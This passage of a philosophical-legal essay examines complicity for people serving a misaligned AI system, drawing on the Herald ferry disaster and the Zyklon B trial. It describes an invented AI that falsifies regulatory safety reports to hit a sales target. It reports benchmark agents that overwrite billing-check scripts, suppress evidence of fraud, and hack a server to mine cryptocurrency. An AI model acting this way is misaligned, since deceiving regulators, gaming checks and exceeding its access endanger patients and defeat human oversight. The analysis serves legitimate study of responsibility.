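# Complicity in corporate wrongdoing as a precedent for people who serve a misaligned AI system

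## The comparison between a corporation and an AI system

Complicity is responsibility for one's part in a wrong that another commits. Stewart's *Complicity*, a comparative survey of criminal law, summarises it as "responsibility for helping". Many of the hard cases involve companies. When a firm sells a dangerous product or cheats a regulator, it usually does so with the help of people who did not plan the wrong and may not have understood it. Since the 1940s, courts and public inquiries have had to decide what company presidents, engineers and office staff are responsible for when their employer does harm.

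The same question now arises for people who work alongside AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and take actions towards a goal with little human supervision. Such a system resembles a corporation in two ways. A company can pursue a goal that none of its employees chose, because the goal emerged from budgets, committees and sales targets, and an AI agent can likewise arrive at a goal or a method that nobody asked for. Both also need people. A company can act only through its staff, and Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that much the same is true of an AI agent. Once it can pay people through a hiring platform, it can drive, carry things and attend meetings through them, without a robot. "Serving an AI system" here means doing work that the system directs or depends on, whether or not one is formally employed.

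In practice, the same case often involves both a corporation and an AI system, because companies are among the main users of AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, an Oxford workshop announcement on PhilEvents, lists the analogy between AI and organisations as one theme and the embedding of AI systems in organisations as another. If an AI system manages a firm, it may be hard to say whether a given wrong is the system's or the firm's.

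### Agency without blame or legal status

Calling a company or a computer program an agent in the functional sense is a modest claim. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) defines an agent as something that has beliefs, which represent how things are, and goals, which represent how things should be, and that acts on the two together. The paper also proposes a test for when the definition applies, which is whether an explanation that treats the thing as a chooser is clearly better than one that does not. A thermostat fails this test because, although one can say that it "believes" the room is cold and "wants" it warmer, the mechanical explanation is just as good and simpler. A system may pass if it is so complex that nobody can in practice explain its behaviour from its low-level algorithm.

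Companies, like AI systems, may count as agents. Economists routinely predict what a firm will do by treating it as a profit maximiser, and List calls group agents and AI systems "two different examples of a similar phenomenon". A group agent is an organisation that forms its own beliefs and goals through its procedures and acts on them, unlike a crowd at a road accident. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* credits the philosopher Peter French with distinguishing a loose collection of people from an organisation with decision procedures that outlast its members. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) recounts the critics' objection that groups have intentions only in an "as-if" sense.

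Very little about blame follows from this. On List's account, great apes plausibly choose between options and control what they do, but they largely lack the capacity for moral thought that moral responsibility requires. He also distinguishes agency from consciousness, since a system could meet every condition for agency and experience nothing. In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) examines the separate question of whether the usual case for holding companies morally responsible extends to machines.

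Legal personhood is the status that lets an entity own property, make contracts and bear liability. States grant it to corporations, as Chesterman (2026) explains in *From Slaves to Synths?*, but no AI system has it yet, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). A court can therefore fine a company without deciding whether companies have minds, but it cannot fine an AI system, even one that is an agent in the functional sense.

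### Misalignment, and an invented example

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers and users did not want. In the simplest cases, the goal is ordinary and only the means are unwanted. Krook imagines a user who tells an AI agent to make lots of money and returns some weeks later to find that it has hired people and built a pyramid scheme.

In an invented example with the same structure, a company distributes prescription drugs. Its owners have put an AI system in charge of daily business and given it a sales target. The system sets prices, answers pharmacies, assigns work to staff and prepares the safety reports that the company must send to the regulator. Pharmacists begin to write in about patients who collapse after taking one of the best-selling drugs. If the regulator learned of this, it might suspend sales, and the system would miss its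 target. Without being told to by any human, the system rewrites the reports so that the collapses appear as minor complaints or do not appear at all.

Three people keep this going. A clerk follows the system's instruction to file the altered reports with the regulator. A technician maintains the system's access to the company's files and accounts, and sees its logs. A director signs the documents that the system prepares and has the formal authority to switch it off. The example leaves open how much each of them understands, because much of the analysis depends on it.

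*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes behaviour close to that of the AI system in this comparison. The benchmark compares agents ordered to reach an outcome by improper means with agents given only a performance target. In a healthcare-billing scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused when the prompt demanded "upcoding", which means billing for costlier treatment than the patient had. When the prompt applied only financial pressure, the same model overwrote the scripts that assign and check the billing codes, so that more cases qualified for higher payment. One explanation the researchers offer is that an explicit order makes the conflict with the rules easy to notice, while a model given only a target may treat a safeguard as a defect to repair.

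Other results are mixed. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, tested 16 models as agents tasked with maximising a company's profit. In a majority of runs, they suppressed evidence of fraud and violent crime to protect the company. Those agents put their firm's interest above the law, which is somewhat different from working against the people who deployed them. In the simulated coffee trade of *CoffeeBench* (2026), by contrast, agents that maximised net income showed no misconduct, and none even messaged its direct rival. All of these results come from simulations, so they make the drug distributor believable but don't show how often a real one would go wrong.

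### What makes a helper complicit

To establish complicity, Anglo-American criminal lawyers look for a wrong committed by someone else (the principal), a contribution to it by the accomplice, and the accomplice's guilty state of mind about that wrong. In agency law, "principal" means the person on whose behalf an agent acts, but here it means the person who commits the main wrong. In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) describes an accomplice's liability as derivative and contrasts it with vicarious liability. A parent who pays for a window that a child broke is vicariously liable and may have done nothing wrong, whereas an accomplice shares in the principal's liability because of something the accomplice chose to do.

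Complicity requires a wrong by a principal, which is hard to establish when the principal is an AI system. Courts can convict an accomplice when the principal is missing or escapes punishment. The draft code in the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft Report 22*, for instance, allows conviction even if the alleged principal was never prosecuted or was acquitted. But the prosecutor must still prove that someone committed the offence, and most serious offences require a state of mind, which, as Krook points out, the law does not attribute to an AI system. Prosecutors might get round this by naming the company as principal, or by charging the person who performed the forbidden act as a principal.

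Bazargan-Forward proposes a more radical solution, which is to rely much less on derivative liability. He compares a man who asks a friend to kill an innocent enemy, with a 60 per cent chance that the friend will do it, with the same man building a killing machine that works 60 per cent of the time. The enemy dies in both cases, and Bazargan-Forward sees no difference in the basis of the man's liability, because in both he culpably did something that caused a death. If he is right, it matters less whether an agent or a mechanism stands between a person and a harm. However, the man wants the death and sets everything in motion, whereas the clerk joins a scheme that the system started, so the argument needs further work before it applies to the clerk.

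A very small contribution can make someone complicit. In *R v Giannetto* (1997), as Krook reports it, the English Court of Appeal accepted that a husband encourages his wife's murder if he answers "oh goody" when another man says he will kill her. The principal also does not have to know about the help. In Bazargan-Forward's example, a bystander with a grudge against a bank sees it being robbed, notices a patrol car and distracts the officers by pretending to need assistance. The bystander is an accomplice even though the robbers never learn of the help. A person can therefore help an AI system even if the system does not share a plan with anyone or regard anyone as its helper.

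Theorists disagree about whether people can be complicit when their help makes no difference. Suppose that hundreds of criminals each give a little money towards hiring an assassin, and the total far exceeds the assassin's fee, so no single gift is needed. Christopher Kutz holds the donors complicit because they meant to take part, whatever their money did. The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Complicity and causality*, denies that anyone can be complicit in a wrong without making a difference to it. Bazargan-Forward sides broadly with Kutz and bases liability on authorisation. On his account, if someone agrees to act at your behest, you can be liable for what that person foreseeably does towards the goal you set. This fits someone who puts an AI system to work better than someone who takes instructions from one. The dispute matters in practice for the clerk because the system can assign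 the filing to someone else within seconds if the clerk refuses.

Lawyers also disagree about what state of mind an accomplice must have. Judge Learned Hand held in *United States v. Peoni* (1938) that an accomplice must act with the purpose that the crime succeed. Others think it is enough to know that one's act will enable the crime, and some would let the requirement vary with the offence. A clerk who knows what the reports conceal but only wants to keep a job could be innocent under Hand's test and guilty under a knowledge test. Some people are wilfully blind, meaning that they deliberately avoid knowledge of a fact they believe is probably true. Krook expects that a "don't ask questions" attitude might satisfy the guilty-mind requirement for people hired by AI agents.

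Civil law has a parallel rule. *Acting with AI* (2026) cites an American restatement of tort law under which a person is liable for damages for giving substantial assistance or encouragement to another's breach of duty.

### Excuse and justification

Someone who helped may still be able to justify or excuse what they did. To justify an act is to claim that it was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances. To excuse it is to concede that it was wrong but deny that the person deserves blame for it. If the clerk filed a false report because a colleague had threatened the clerk's family, the clerk would be offering an excuse. If the clerk filed it to stay in the job for one more week and copy the original letters for the regulator, the clerk would be offering a justification. The distinction also matters for anyone who helped the clerk. Someone who helps with a justified act has usually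 not helped with a wrong, but an excuse applies only to the person who has it, so a helper who was under no threat cannot rely on the clerk's excuse.

Moral philosophers usually call ignorance an excuse, while criminal lawyers more often treat it as the prosecutor's failure to prove the required state of mind. Under the rule of innocent agency, courts treat someone who commits a crime through an unknowing person as the principal. Krook illustrates the rule with the old English case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and passed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder and did not convict his wife.

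If an AI system took Saunders's place, there would be nobody in that role to convict. Writers use the term "responsibility gap", coined by Andreas Matthias in 2004, for cases like this, where no one seems to meet the conditions of responsibility for a harm. In Krook's analysis of the pyramid scheme, the user intended no crime, the developer did not foresee one, and a court cannot try the AI system. That leaves the people the system hired, whose liability depends on what they knew. Krook may be too quick to clear the developer. His own examples include an Alibaba agent that, by his account, hacked a server during training to mine cryptocurrency, and as companies publish more such incidents, it becomes harder for any of them to claim they were surprised. Even so, his analysis explains why the people the system hired deserve attention, since in some cases they may be the only humans who could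 be convicted.

### Rank, distance and orders

Corporate cases bear on the clerk, the technician and the director through three questions.

Does low rank reduce a person's responsibility? The clerk can do little more than decline to file a report, while the director has the formal power to stop the whole system. Responsibility might grow with the power to prevent harm, or everyone who knowingly takes part might be responsible, however junior, with rank affecting only the size of the penalty.

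Distance from the decision or the harm may reduce a person's complicity. The technician never touches a report and does work that an honest distributor would need just as much, but the technician also sees the logs. Distance doesn't necessarily correspond to rank either. The clerk is the lowest-ranking person in the company but the closest to the false statement, while the director, who ranks highest, may never have read one of the pharmacists' letters.

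A person who pleads superior orders claims to have acted on the command of someone entitled to give it. The plea is often made together with necessity, the claim that threats or circumstances left no reasonable choice, which lawyers often call duress when the pressure is a person's threat. When the command comes from an AI system, it is harder to say whether the system was entitled to give it. The owners put the system in charge of the clerk's work, so its instructions carry the company's authority, but they never authorised it to deceive the regulator. An employee whose human manager is secretly breaking the law is in a similar position. The clerk sees only an instruction on a screen and may have no easy way to tell whether it was authorised.

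## The Herald of Free Enterprise: a corporate wrong that no employee chose

Philosophers who think that a company can carry more blame than its staff often use the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a British car ferry. On the evening of 6 March 1987, it left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover with its bow doors open. The vehicle deck behind the doors had no walls across it to hold water back. As the ferry gathered speed outside the harbour, the sea came in over the bow, ran to one side and tipped the ship over within minutes. The British government's page *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* gives the number of deaths as 193, five more than the official investigation had confirmed by September 1987.

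### What the crew and the managers did

A judge, Mr Justice Sheen, led the investigation, and his report describes a series of mostly small failures. The assistant bosun, a junior member of the deck crew, was responsible for closing the doors. He had fallen asleep in his cabin after finishing some cleaning work and slept through the loudspeaker call to stations. His immediate superior, the bosun, was the last man to leave the vehicle deck. The bosun told the inquiry that he did not close the doors because that had never been part of his duties.

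The chief officer was in charge of loading, and a 1984 company instruction required the loading officer to make sure the doors were secure when the ship left port. Officers had come to read this as a duty to see that the assistant bosun was at the door controls. That evening the chief officer thought he saw the assistant bosun coming, and left for the bridge. The company also wanted the officer of the watch on the bridge about 15 minutes before sailing, which was impossible if the same officer was still loading cars.

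The captain, David Lewry, could not see the doors from the bridge and had no warning light for them. Company orders allowed a captain to assume that the ship was ready for sea unless somebody reported a problem. Nobody reported one, because the man who was supposed to close the doors was asleep.

Sheen found that the company's ships had sailed with open doors on at least five earlier occasions, and that managers ashore knew of some of these but had not warned the other captains. On one of those occasions, in 1983, the assistant bosun of a sister ship had also fallen asleep. In 1985 one of the company's captains asked for warning lights on the bridge. The managers passed his request round but did not fit the lights. One wrote back to ask whether captains needed an indicator to tell them that the man on the doors was "awake and sober".

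Sheen called the chief officer's failure the most immediate fault and suspended the certificates of the chief officer and the captain. But he placed the underlying faults higher up, with directors who had never asked themselves what orders they ought to give for the safety of their ships. He described the company as "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. The company's lawyer had told the inquiry in its first days that the company "takes full responsibility" and that the cause was "avoidable human error both afloat and ashore", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ferry Owners Take Blame for Disaster, Admit Errors*.

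### Why the prosecution failed

An inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing, and in June 1989 the Director of Public Prosecutions brought manslaughter charges against seven individuals, from the assistant bosun up to director level, and against the company, by then renamed P&O European Ferries. P&O argued that only a human being could commit manslaughter and lost on that point, so the case went to trial.

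The trial lasted 27 days. The prosecution had to show recklessness, and it alleged an "obvious" risk that the ferry would sail with its doors open, capsize and kill people. The judge, Sir Michael Turner, did not think the evidence showed that the risk was obvious. He said that it "was not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*. He directed the jury to acquit the company and five of the individuals, including Lewry. The prosecution then dropped its case against the chief officer and the assistant bosun.

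The company escaped conviction because of the identification doctrine, which the Law Commission's *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996) explains in detail. (The Law Commission reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reforms.) Under this doctrine, a company could commit manslaughter only if someone senior enough to count as the company itself was personally guilty of it. The evidence was not enough to convict any such person, so the case against P&O failed too. Turner also refused to find the company guilty by combining the faults of several people.

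This rule rewarded the kind of disorder Sheen had criticised. Nobody at the company had overall charge of safety, which made the ships more dangerous and a senior person whose guilt would count as the company's harder to find. The Law Commission repeated critics' warnings that a shrewd management could protect itself by handing safety to semi-independent managers or outside contractors. It found only four prosecutions of companies for manslaughter in English history and one conviction, of what was in effect a one-man business. Parliament replaced the rule with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, under which a jury considers how senior management organised the company's activities.

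### Pettit's argument that the company was to blame

The philosopher Philip Pettit discusses the Herald in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). If we add up the blame that each person on the ship and in the offices deserves, the total may seem too small for what happened, because each has some excuse, such as ignorance, pressure of work or the small size of their part. Pettit calls this a deficit of responsibility. He argues that the company can make up the deficit, since it can be fully responsible for a harm even when its members are only slightly responsible.

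He sets three conditions for holding any agent, person or group, responsible. The agent must face a moral choice, in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong. It must be able to judge the options in those terms and have access to the evidence it needs to do so. It must also have enough control to choose on the basis of its judgement.

The Herald's owners clearly faced a moral choice, since lives depended on how they ran their ships. They could also have formed a judgement about it. On Pettit's account, a company can reach a view on whether something is right the same way it reaches a view on fares, when its members consider the question and adopt an answer. Managers had evidence to consider, since they had the 1985 request for warning lights and knew of some of the earlier incidents.

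Control is harder to establish, because everything a company does is also something a person does. Pettit answers with the example of a sealed flask of boiling water that cracks. One molecule breaks the glass, but the water's temperature made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, he thinks, a company can make it likely that some employee will perform an act, and then both the company and the employee control it. Nobody wanted the Herald's doors open, but the company relied on one tired man to close them, with no dependable check and no warning light, so a ferry was likely to sail with open doors sooner or later, whoever was on duty.

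Pettit adds a practical reason to hold groups responsible. If we never do, people can organise themselves so that the group does the harm and no individual is ever much to blame.

### A vote that commits a company against its members

All of this assumes that a company can have views of its own that are not just its members' views. Christian List and Pettit defend that assumption with a paradox about voting. In an invented version, three managers of a ferry company must decide whether its ships are safe without warning lights. All three agree that the ships are safe if and only if the crew reliably close the doors and an officer reliably checks them.

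| | Do the crew reliably close the doors? | Does an officer reliably check? | Are the ships safe without lights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each manager's own answers are consistent. Two of the three managers accept that the crew close the doors, and two accept that an officer checks. Together these two claims imply that the ships are safe, but two of the managers reject that conclusion.

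The company cannot act on all three results. It could follow the vote on safety and fit the lights, but it would have no reasons to give for doing so, because it officially believes that both the crew and the officers are reliable. Or it could vote only on the two premises and accept whatever follows, in which case it would send its ships out without lights although two of its three managers think that unsafe. Organisations often do something like this without planning to, because they settle questions at separate meetings and treat earlier decisions as fixed.

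Suppose manager C now agrees with B on both premises, that the crew close the doors and that no officer checks. C still thinks the ships unsafe, so the votes on safety don't change: A says yes, and B and C say no. But the claim that an officer checks now loses by two to one, so a company that votes on the premises concludes that its ships are not safe. The same individual opinions about safety can therefore go with either corporate opinion about safety. List and Pettit infer from this that a group's attitude to a question is not simply a function of its members' attitudes to that question. It still depends on the members, because their votes on the premises settle it.

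Other rules besides majority voting have this problem. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always produce complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts every consistent combination of individual views, gives all members equal weight and treats every proposition in the same way.

Sheen's findings describe no vote like this at the company that owned the Herald. He complained that the directors had not considered the question at all, so the paradox doesn't explain the disaster. It supports an earlier step in Pettit's argument, that a company can hold a view and could have considered the question. Someone could accept this and still think that all the blame belonged to individuals.

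### The individualist reply

An article in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics* takes this position. It leaves open whether companies are agents and argues that in most cases like the Herald no blame is missing. Blame seems to be missing, on this view, because we judge each person by the care we would expect of somebody acting alone. People who act as part of a group owe more care than that, because the group increases both the harm they can do and the harm they can prevent.

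The article illustrates the point with car parts. A driver who buys one replacement part can ignore a one-in-a-million chance that it will fail dangerously. If a manufacturer buys a million such parts, the chance that at least one fails dangerously is about 63 per cent, so whoever decides to buy them has to take the risk seriously.

After the trial, Lewry's lawyer said that the procedure for closing the ferries' doors had proved safe on 60,000 Channel crossings, the Los Angeles Times reported. Sheen had counted at least five sailings with open doors. The two figures may not cover the same ships and years, but together they suggest a rate of about one in 12,000. At that rate, a captain who made a thousand crossings had roughly an 8 per cent chance of ever sailing with open doors, and he might reasonably never think about it. A manager who heard of such incidents from the whole fleet had much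 more reason to expect another. So Turner's remark that the risk was not obvious to any of the defendants is easier to accept about the captain than about the managers.

Some members of a group also have the knowledge and authority to change its rules, and the article assigns them "caretaker responsibility." Like a child or a dangerous dog, a group needs caretakers because it cannot take moral care by itself. Caretakers often have to act long before the harm. When a bus crashes because its brakes fail, the driver may have done nothing wrong, while someone in the office is to blame for not ordering more thorough checks. (American courts have applied a related idea to company officers in criminal law.) In the Herald case, caretaker responsibility puts most of the blame on the managers who dismissed the request for lights and the directors who gave no thought to safety, which leaves little of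 the deficit.

The article also objects to blaming the company as such. A company cannot feel guilt or pressure except through its members, and if "the company" is supposed to reform itself, each member may wait for someone else to start. Defenders of collective responsibility usually reply that the company's blame passes to its members. The article rejects this as unfair and describes an engineer at a car company who believes a cheap ignition switch is dangerous. She votes against it, keeps raising it with her superiors, writes to the board and publishes a warning, and the company demotes her. The switch later causes six deaths. It would be absurd to blame her as a member of the company. The captain who asked for warning lights in 1985 was in a somewhat similar position, although he took fewer risks.

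In the Herald case, the individualist reply seems to me stronger than Pettit's account, because so much of what went wrong goes back to particular people who had been warned and had the authority to act.

The invented vote is a harder case for the individualist. Two of the three managers can see that their company is about to do something they think unsafe, and an individualist can fairly say that they ought to speak up and reopen the question. But if the company settles the two premises in different years with different managers, perhaps nobody sees the whole table of votes. A good caretaker would add a final review, although List and Pettit's proof means that no procedure will have every feature one might want. So everyone could take all the care they owed and the company could still act on a conclusion that most of them would have rejected. Pettit would hold the company responsible for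 that, while an individualist would have to call it bad luck.

In practice the two sides disagree less than this suggests. The article accepts that courts should make companies pay for harm, whether or not anyone in them was morally to blame. One can also blame a company without blaming every member. The article replies that blame puts no pressure on anyone to change things if it falls on no individual. This seems to overlook that a heavy fine or a conviction gives the people who run a company a strong reason to act, even if it places no blame on the engineer who protested.

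### From companies to AI systems

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence, which is a stronger claim than that companies resemble AI systems. People create organisations, which take in information and pursue goals, though they do so through people and procedures rather than a computer's circuits.

He argues that group agents are real by applying much the same explanatory test that a thermostat fails. If we need to treat something as an agent to explain what it does, we have a provisional reason to believe it is one, just as physicists have reason to believe in electromagnetic fields because they need them in their explanations. The reason is provisional because a better theory might not need the agent. Scholars of international relations, for instance, explain the Cold War by modeling the United States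 and the Soviet Union as players in a strategic game.

List supports the parallel by comparing two tests. Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether an observer could tell its behaviour from an intelligent human's. Under Daniel Dennett's test, which is close to List's own, a thing counts as an agent if treating it as one helps us predict it. People and complex animals pass this test, but volcanoes do not. Both tests are based on behaviour, whatever a thing is made of, so a company or a computer program can in principle pass.

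List is mainly concerned with AI systems that, unlike a robotic floor cleaner, make high-stakes decisions or operate fairly freely in uncontrolled surroundings. The system that runs the drug distributor does both, and it plainly has a goal of its own in the relevant sense. We don't need a voting paradox to see that its plan to hide the collapses is not just the clerk's plan.

Pettit's conditions for responsibility are more demanding. The distributor's system faces a choice that matters morally, and it has enough control to rewrite the reports or leave them alone. It has also read the pharmacists' letters, but it is doubtful whether it can judge that hiding them is wrong and act on that judgement. A company can rely on its members for this ability, even though the Herald's owners failed to ask theirs, but an AI system would need to have it itself. List therefore separates intentional agency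 from moral agency. He thinks AI systems might one day achieve both, but he wants someone else to accept liability where they do not.

If the system cannot make moral judgements, the idea of a caretaker becomes more important. The article in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics* briefly applies this idea to AI and argues that producers' duties at least partly close the responsibility gap. Producers have to design their systems with care and decide whether to release them at all. The distributor's owners, who put the system in charge and gave it a sales target, have a similar duty.

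### The clerk's own share

Blaming the company or the system does not clear the people who act for it. Pettit holds that people who carry out a group's act remain responsible for their part to the extent that they could have refused. It is no excuse that the group would have found somebody else, so it does not help the clerk much that the system could quickly reassign the filing.

How much blame the clerk deserves depends largely on what the clerk knows. The individualist article would not blame employees who knew nothing of a decision or of how the company made it, such as someone in the mailroom. A clerk who files the reports with no reason to suspect them is in the same position. The article also excuses employees who had no power to influence the decision, such as a cleaner who overhears the board's discussions. A clerk who knows what the reports conceal may have as little influence over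 the system as the cleaner has over the board. But unlike the cleaner, the clerk helps carry out the plan by sending a false report to the regulator, and having no influence over the plan does not excuse the clerk's own act.

A clerk who notices something odd, perhaps that the reports have become shorter while the pharmacists' letters have become more frequent, falls between these cases. It was not the job of the Herald's bosun to close the doors, but he was the last man on the deck and could easily have found out who was going to do it. The clerk can likewise easily ask the director about the reports. Going to the regulator may mean losing the job, and it is harder to say at what point the clerk is obliged to take that risk.

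The director and the owners owe more, because they can change how the company works. At the company that owned the Herald, several layers of managers stood between the bosun and the board, and each could have done something about the doors. The distributor has replaced most such managers with an AI system. The managers' duties of care now fall on the owners, who chose to run the company that way, and on the director, who can still switch the system off. They do not pass to the clerk, who has gained no authority from the change.

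## The Zyklon B trial: knowledge, position and distance from the crime

Nobody who worked for the Herald's owners wanted the ship to sink, but employees are in a different position when somebody intends the harm and their firm supplies the means. In March 1946, a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a pest-control firm that had sold the SS Zyklon B, the poison gas the SS used to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. Bruno Tesch owned the firm, Karl Weinbacher was his deputy and Joachim Drosihn was its senior gassing technician. The court sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death and acquitted Drosihn. All three faced the same charge but had different ranks and duties, so the trial is a useful test of how much knowledge, position and distance matter.

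### What the prosecution had to prove

Zyklon B was almost pure prussic acid. Its ordinary use was to kill lice, and the army and the SS bought it for that purpose in barracks and camps. Tesch & Stabenow had the sole right to sell it east of the Elbe, as Tesch explained in a sworn statement now in The National Archives. The firm took the orders, but another company made the gas and shipped it directly to the customer. According to the prosecution, Auschwitz was getting nearly two tons a month by early 1944.

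The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947) summarizes the evidence and the speeches. The charge was that the accused had supplied gas for the killing of interned Allied nationals, "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used". Carl Stirling, the judge advocate, advised the officers who sat as judges that they must be sure that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that this gas had come from Tesch & Stabenow, and that the accused had known what it was for.

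Most of the trial was about what the three men knew, but Tesch's counsel also argued that selling a product with legitimate uses could not be a war crime, even if the seller knew something of the other use. The convictions imply that the court disagreed. Counsel also claimed that the SS must have had other suppliers, and the prosecutor replied that the firm had a monopoly in the area.

### The evidence against each man

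The evidence against Tesch came mainly from his office staff. Emil Sehm, a bookkeeper, testified that in autumn 1942 he had found a report Tesch had dictated after a business trip. In Sehm's account, army leaders had told Tesch that burying the growing number of Jews they shot was becoming unhygienic, and that they meant to kill them with prussic acid instead. He said Tesch had suggested releasing the gas in a closed space, as was done with vermin, and had offered to train SS men. Sehm made a note of this and burned it the next day on a friend's advice. Erna Biagini, who ran the firm's registry, remembered a travel report that mentioned the gas could kill people as well as vermin. Anna Uenzelmann, a stenographer, said that Tesch had told her about the gassing of human beings and had seemed as shocked as she was.

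Tesch denied all of it. His counsel asked why a careful man would leave a state secret in a file that any typist could open. Stirling thought the prosecution's case drew more strength from Tesch's character than from the disputed travel report, since such a man "must have known every little thing about his business".

No witness or document directly showed that Weinbacher knew. He was the firm's *Procurist*, which under German law gave him authority to do almost anything in its name, and he ran it whenever Tesch was away, up to 200 days a year. The prosecutor argued that he could not have done this job without reading the travel reports. Weinbacher said he had read some of them, but none about killing people. His counsel added that the Auschwitz orders would not have looked odd, because killing people takes much less gas than killing insects. Stirling raised a doubt in Weinbacher's favour,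 asking whether a man who earned commission on profits would have kept watching the figures for one of the firm's less profitable activities.

The court convicted Weinbacher anyway, so it must have inferred his knowledge from his job, which is weak evidence for a death sentence. His counsel also pointed out that he was an employee, like Sehm and Biagini, and that nobody had charged them even though they said they had read about the killing.

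Drosihn was a zoologist who spent about half the year travelling. He fumigated ships and checked that delousing chambers worked, including those in the Sachsenhausen and Ravensbrück camps. He said he had never been to Auschwitz, had never trained SS men and knew nothing about the size of the Auschwitz orders. He also said, contradicting Tesch's testimony, that he had once told Tesch of seeing things in the camps that were contrary to human dignity. The prosecutor could only argue that a senior technician must to some extent have been in the other two defendants' confidence.

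### Why the court acquitted Drosihn

Stirling stressed Drosihn's subordinate position. He asked whether there was any evidence that Drosihn could have influenced or prevented the transfer of gas to Auschwitz, and told the court that if Drosihn could not, knowing how the gas was used could not make him guilty. The Commission recorded no reasons for the verdicts. The court may have accepted Stirling's argument, or it may have doubted that Drosihn knew.

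Drosihn's lack of influence is probably the main reason he was acquitted and Weinbacher was not, because Stirling had told the court that it was sufficient by itself for acquittal. Doubt about Drosihn's knowledge explains the difference less well. The prosecution had no direct evidence of Weinbacher's knowledge either, and Drosihn, unlike Weinbacher, had been inside the camps and disliked what he saw. But Weinbacher had the firm's books and Tesch's reports within reach, and Drosihn usually did not. The two grounds are also hard to separate, since Weinbacher's position gave him both power over the orders and access to information about them.

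A German exhibition panel, Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme's *Tesch & Stabenow Case* (2017), attributes Drosihn's acquittal only to the failure to prove that he influenced sales. According to the panel, he had in fact taught courses for the SS and the army, and he returned to the firm as a partner after his acquittal.

The Nuernberg Military Tribunal considered influence and knowledge together when it judged three board members of Degesch, another company in the Zyklon B trade. It found that the evidence did not show they had any persuasive influence over the company's management or any significant knowledge of how customers used its products.

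Stirling's direction makes sense given the charge, which was supplying gas, because a man with no part in the sales had not supplied any. But subordinates without influence can still be complicit. A warehouse worker who loads the tins, knowing that the SS will use them for murder, has no say over the sale but helps to carry it out.

### Lepora and Goodin's factors

A criminal court has to decide whether an accomplice is guilty, and English law then treats the accomplice much like the principal. An act of 1861, which Kaiserman (2021) quotes in *Against Accomplice Liability*, makes anyone who aids a serious crime liable to punishment "as a principal offender". Moral judgement can be more finely graded. Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin proposed a way to do the grading. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, make an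 accomplice's blame depend on four factors:

- the badness of the principal's wrong (B);
- the accomplice's responsibility for the act of helping (R);
- the size of the contribution (C);
- how far the accomplice shares the principal's purpose (S).

A summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the formula as

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S).

Responsibility (R) depends on whether the person acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing and knew that the principal's act was wrong. If any of these is missing, R is zero and so is the blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but is not to blame for it. Lepora and Goodin also count facts that the person could have discovered and should have taken the trouble to discover.

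The size of the contribution depends partly on how essential it was. Lepora and Goodin test this by asking whether the wrong would still have happened without it in situations close to the actual one. They also consider how close the contribution was to the harm, whether the person could have reversed it, and whether the person made the plan or went along with it. Their précis, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), adds how often the person contributed.

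The formula still yields some blame if C is zero but S is not, although Lepora and Goodin deny that a person who contributes nothing is complicit at all. It must therefore apply only to people who have made at least a potential contribution. The formula's quantities have no established units, so it is best understood as a claim about how the factors combine.

The badness of the wrong was the same for all three men and could hardly have been greater. Tesch's responsibility was high if the witnesses were right about what he knew. His contribution was large, because he owned the firm that held the sales rights, and he repeated it with every order. It may not have been essential, since the SS might have found another supplier. His purpose is harder to judge. If Sehm was right, Tesch proposed the method and helped to plan the killing, but if he was as shocked as Uenzelmann said, he went along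 with somebody else's plan without sharing its purpose. Which account is true considerably affects how much he was to blame, but it did not affect the verdict, because the charge required only that he knowingly supplied the gas.

Weinbacher also made a large contribution, since he confirmed orders and had the authority to refuse them for much of the year. Nothing suggests that he shared the purpose of the SS, so S is zero or close to it, but if he knew, he still bears a great deal of blame under the first half of the formula. If he did not know, Lepora and Goodin would ask whether he should have found out. The charge, however, required actual knowledge. Someone who believes that Weinbacher was merely incurious could therefore hold him seriously to blame and still think the court should have acquitted him.

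Applied to Drosihn, the formula matches Stirling's reasoning. If he contributed nothing to the supply of gas, C is zero, and multiplying it by any amount of knowledge still gives zero. But he could have contributed in ways other than influencing sales. If he taught SS men to handle the gas, as the exhibition panel claims, and some of them later used it on prisoners, then he did contribute, and what he knew matters again. His silence outside the firm could also count. Lepora and Goodin argue that tacitly going along with a wrong becomes complicity when it helps the wrong to happen, for instance because the wrongdoers can rely on nobody reporting them.

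Under the formula, Sehm and Biagini bear some blame, though far less than Weinbacher. They knew a good deal, and their work on the firm's books and files did a little to keep it in business. The British prosecutors used them as witnesses rather than defendants, but that is weak evidence that their conduct was innocent.

### Whether an accomplice must make a difference

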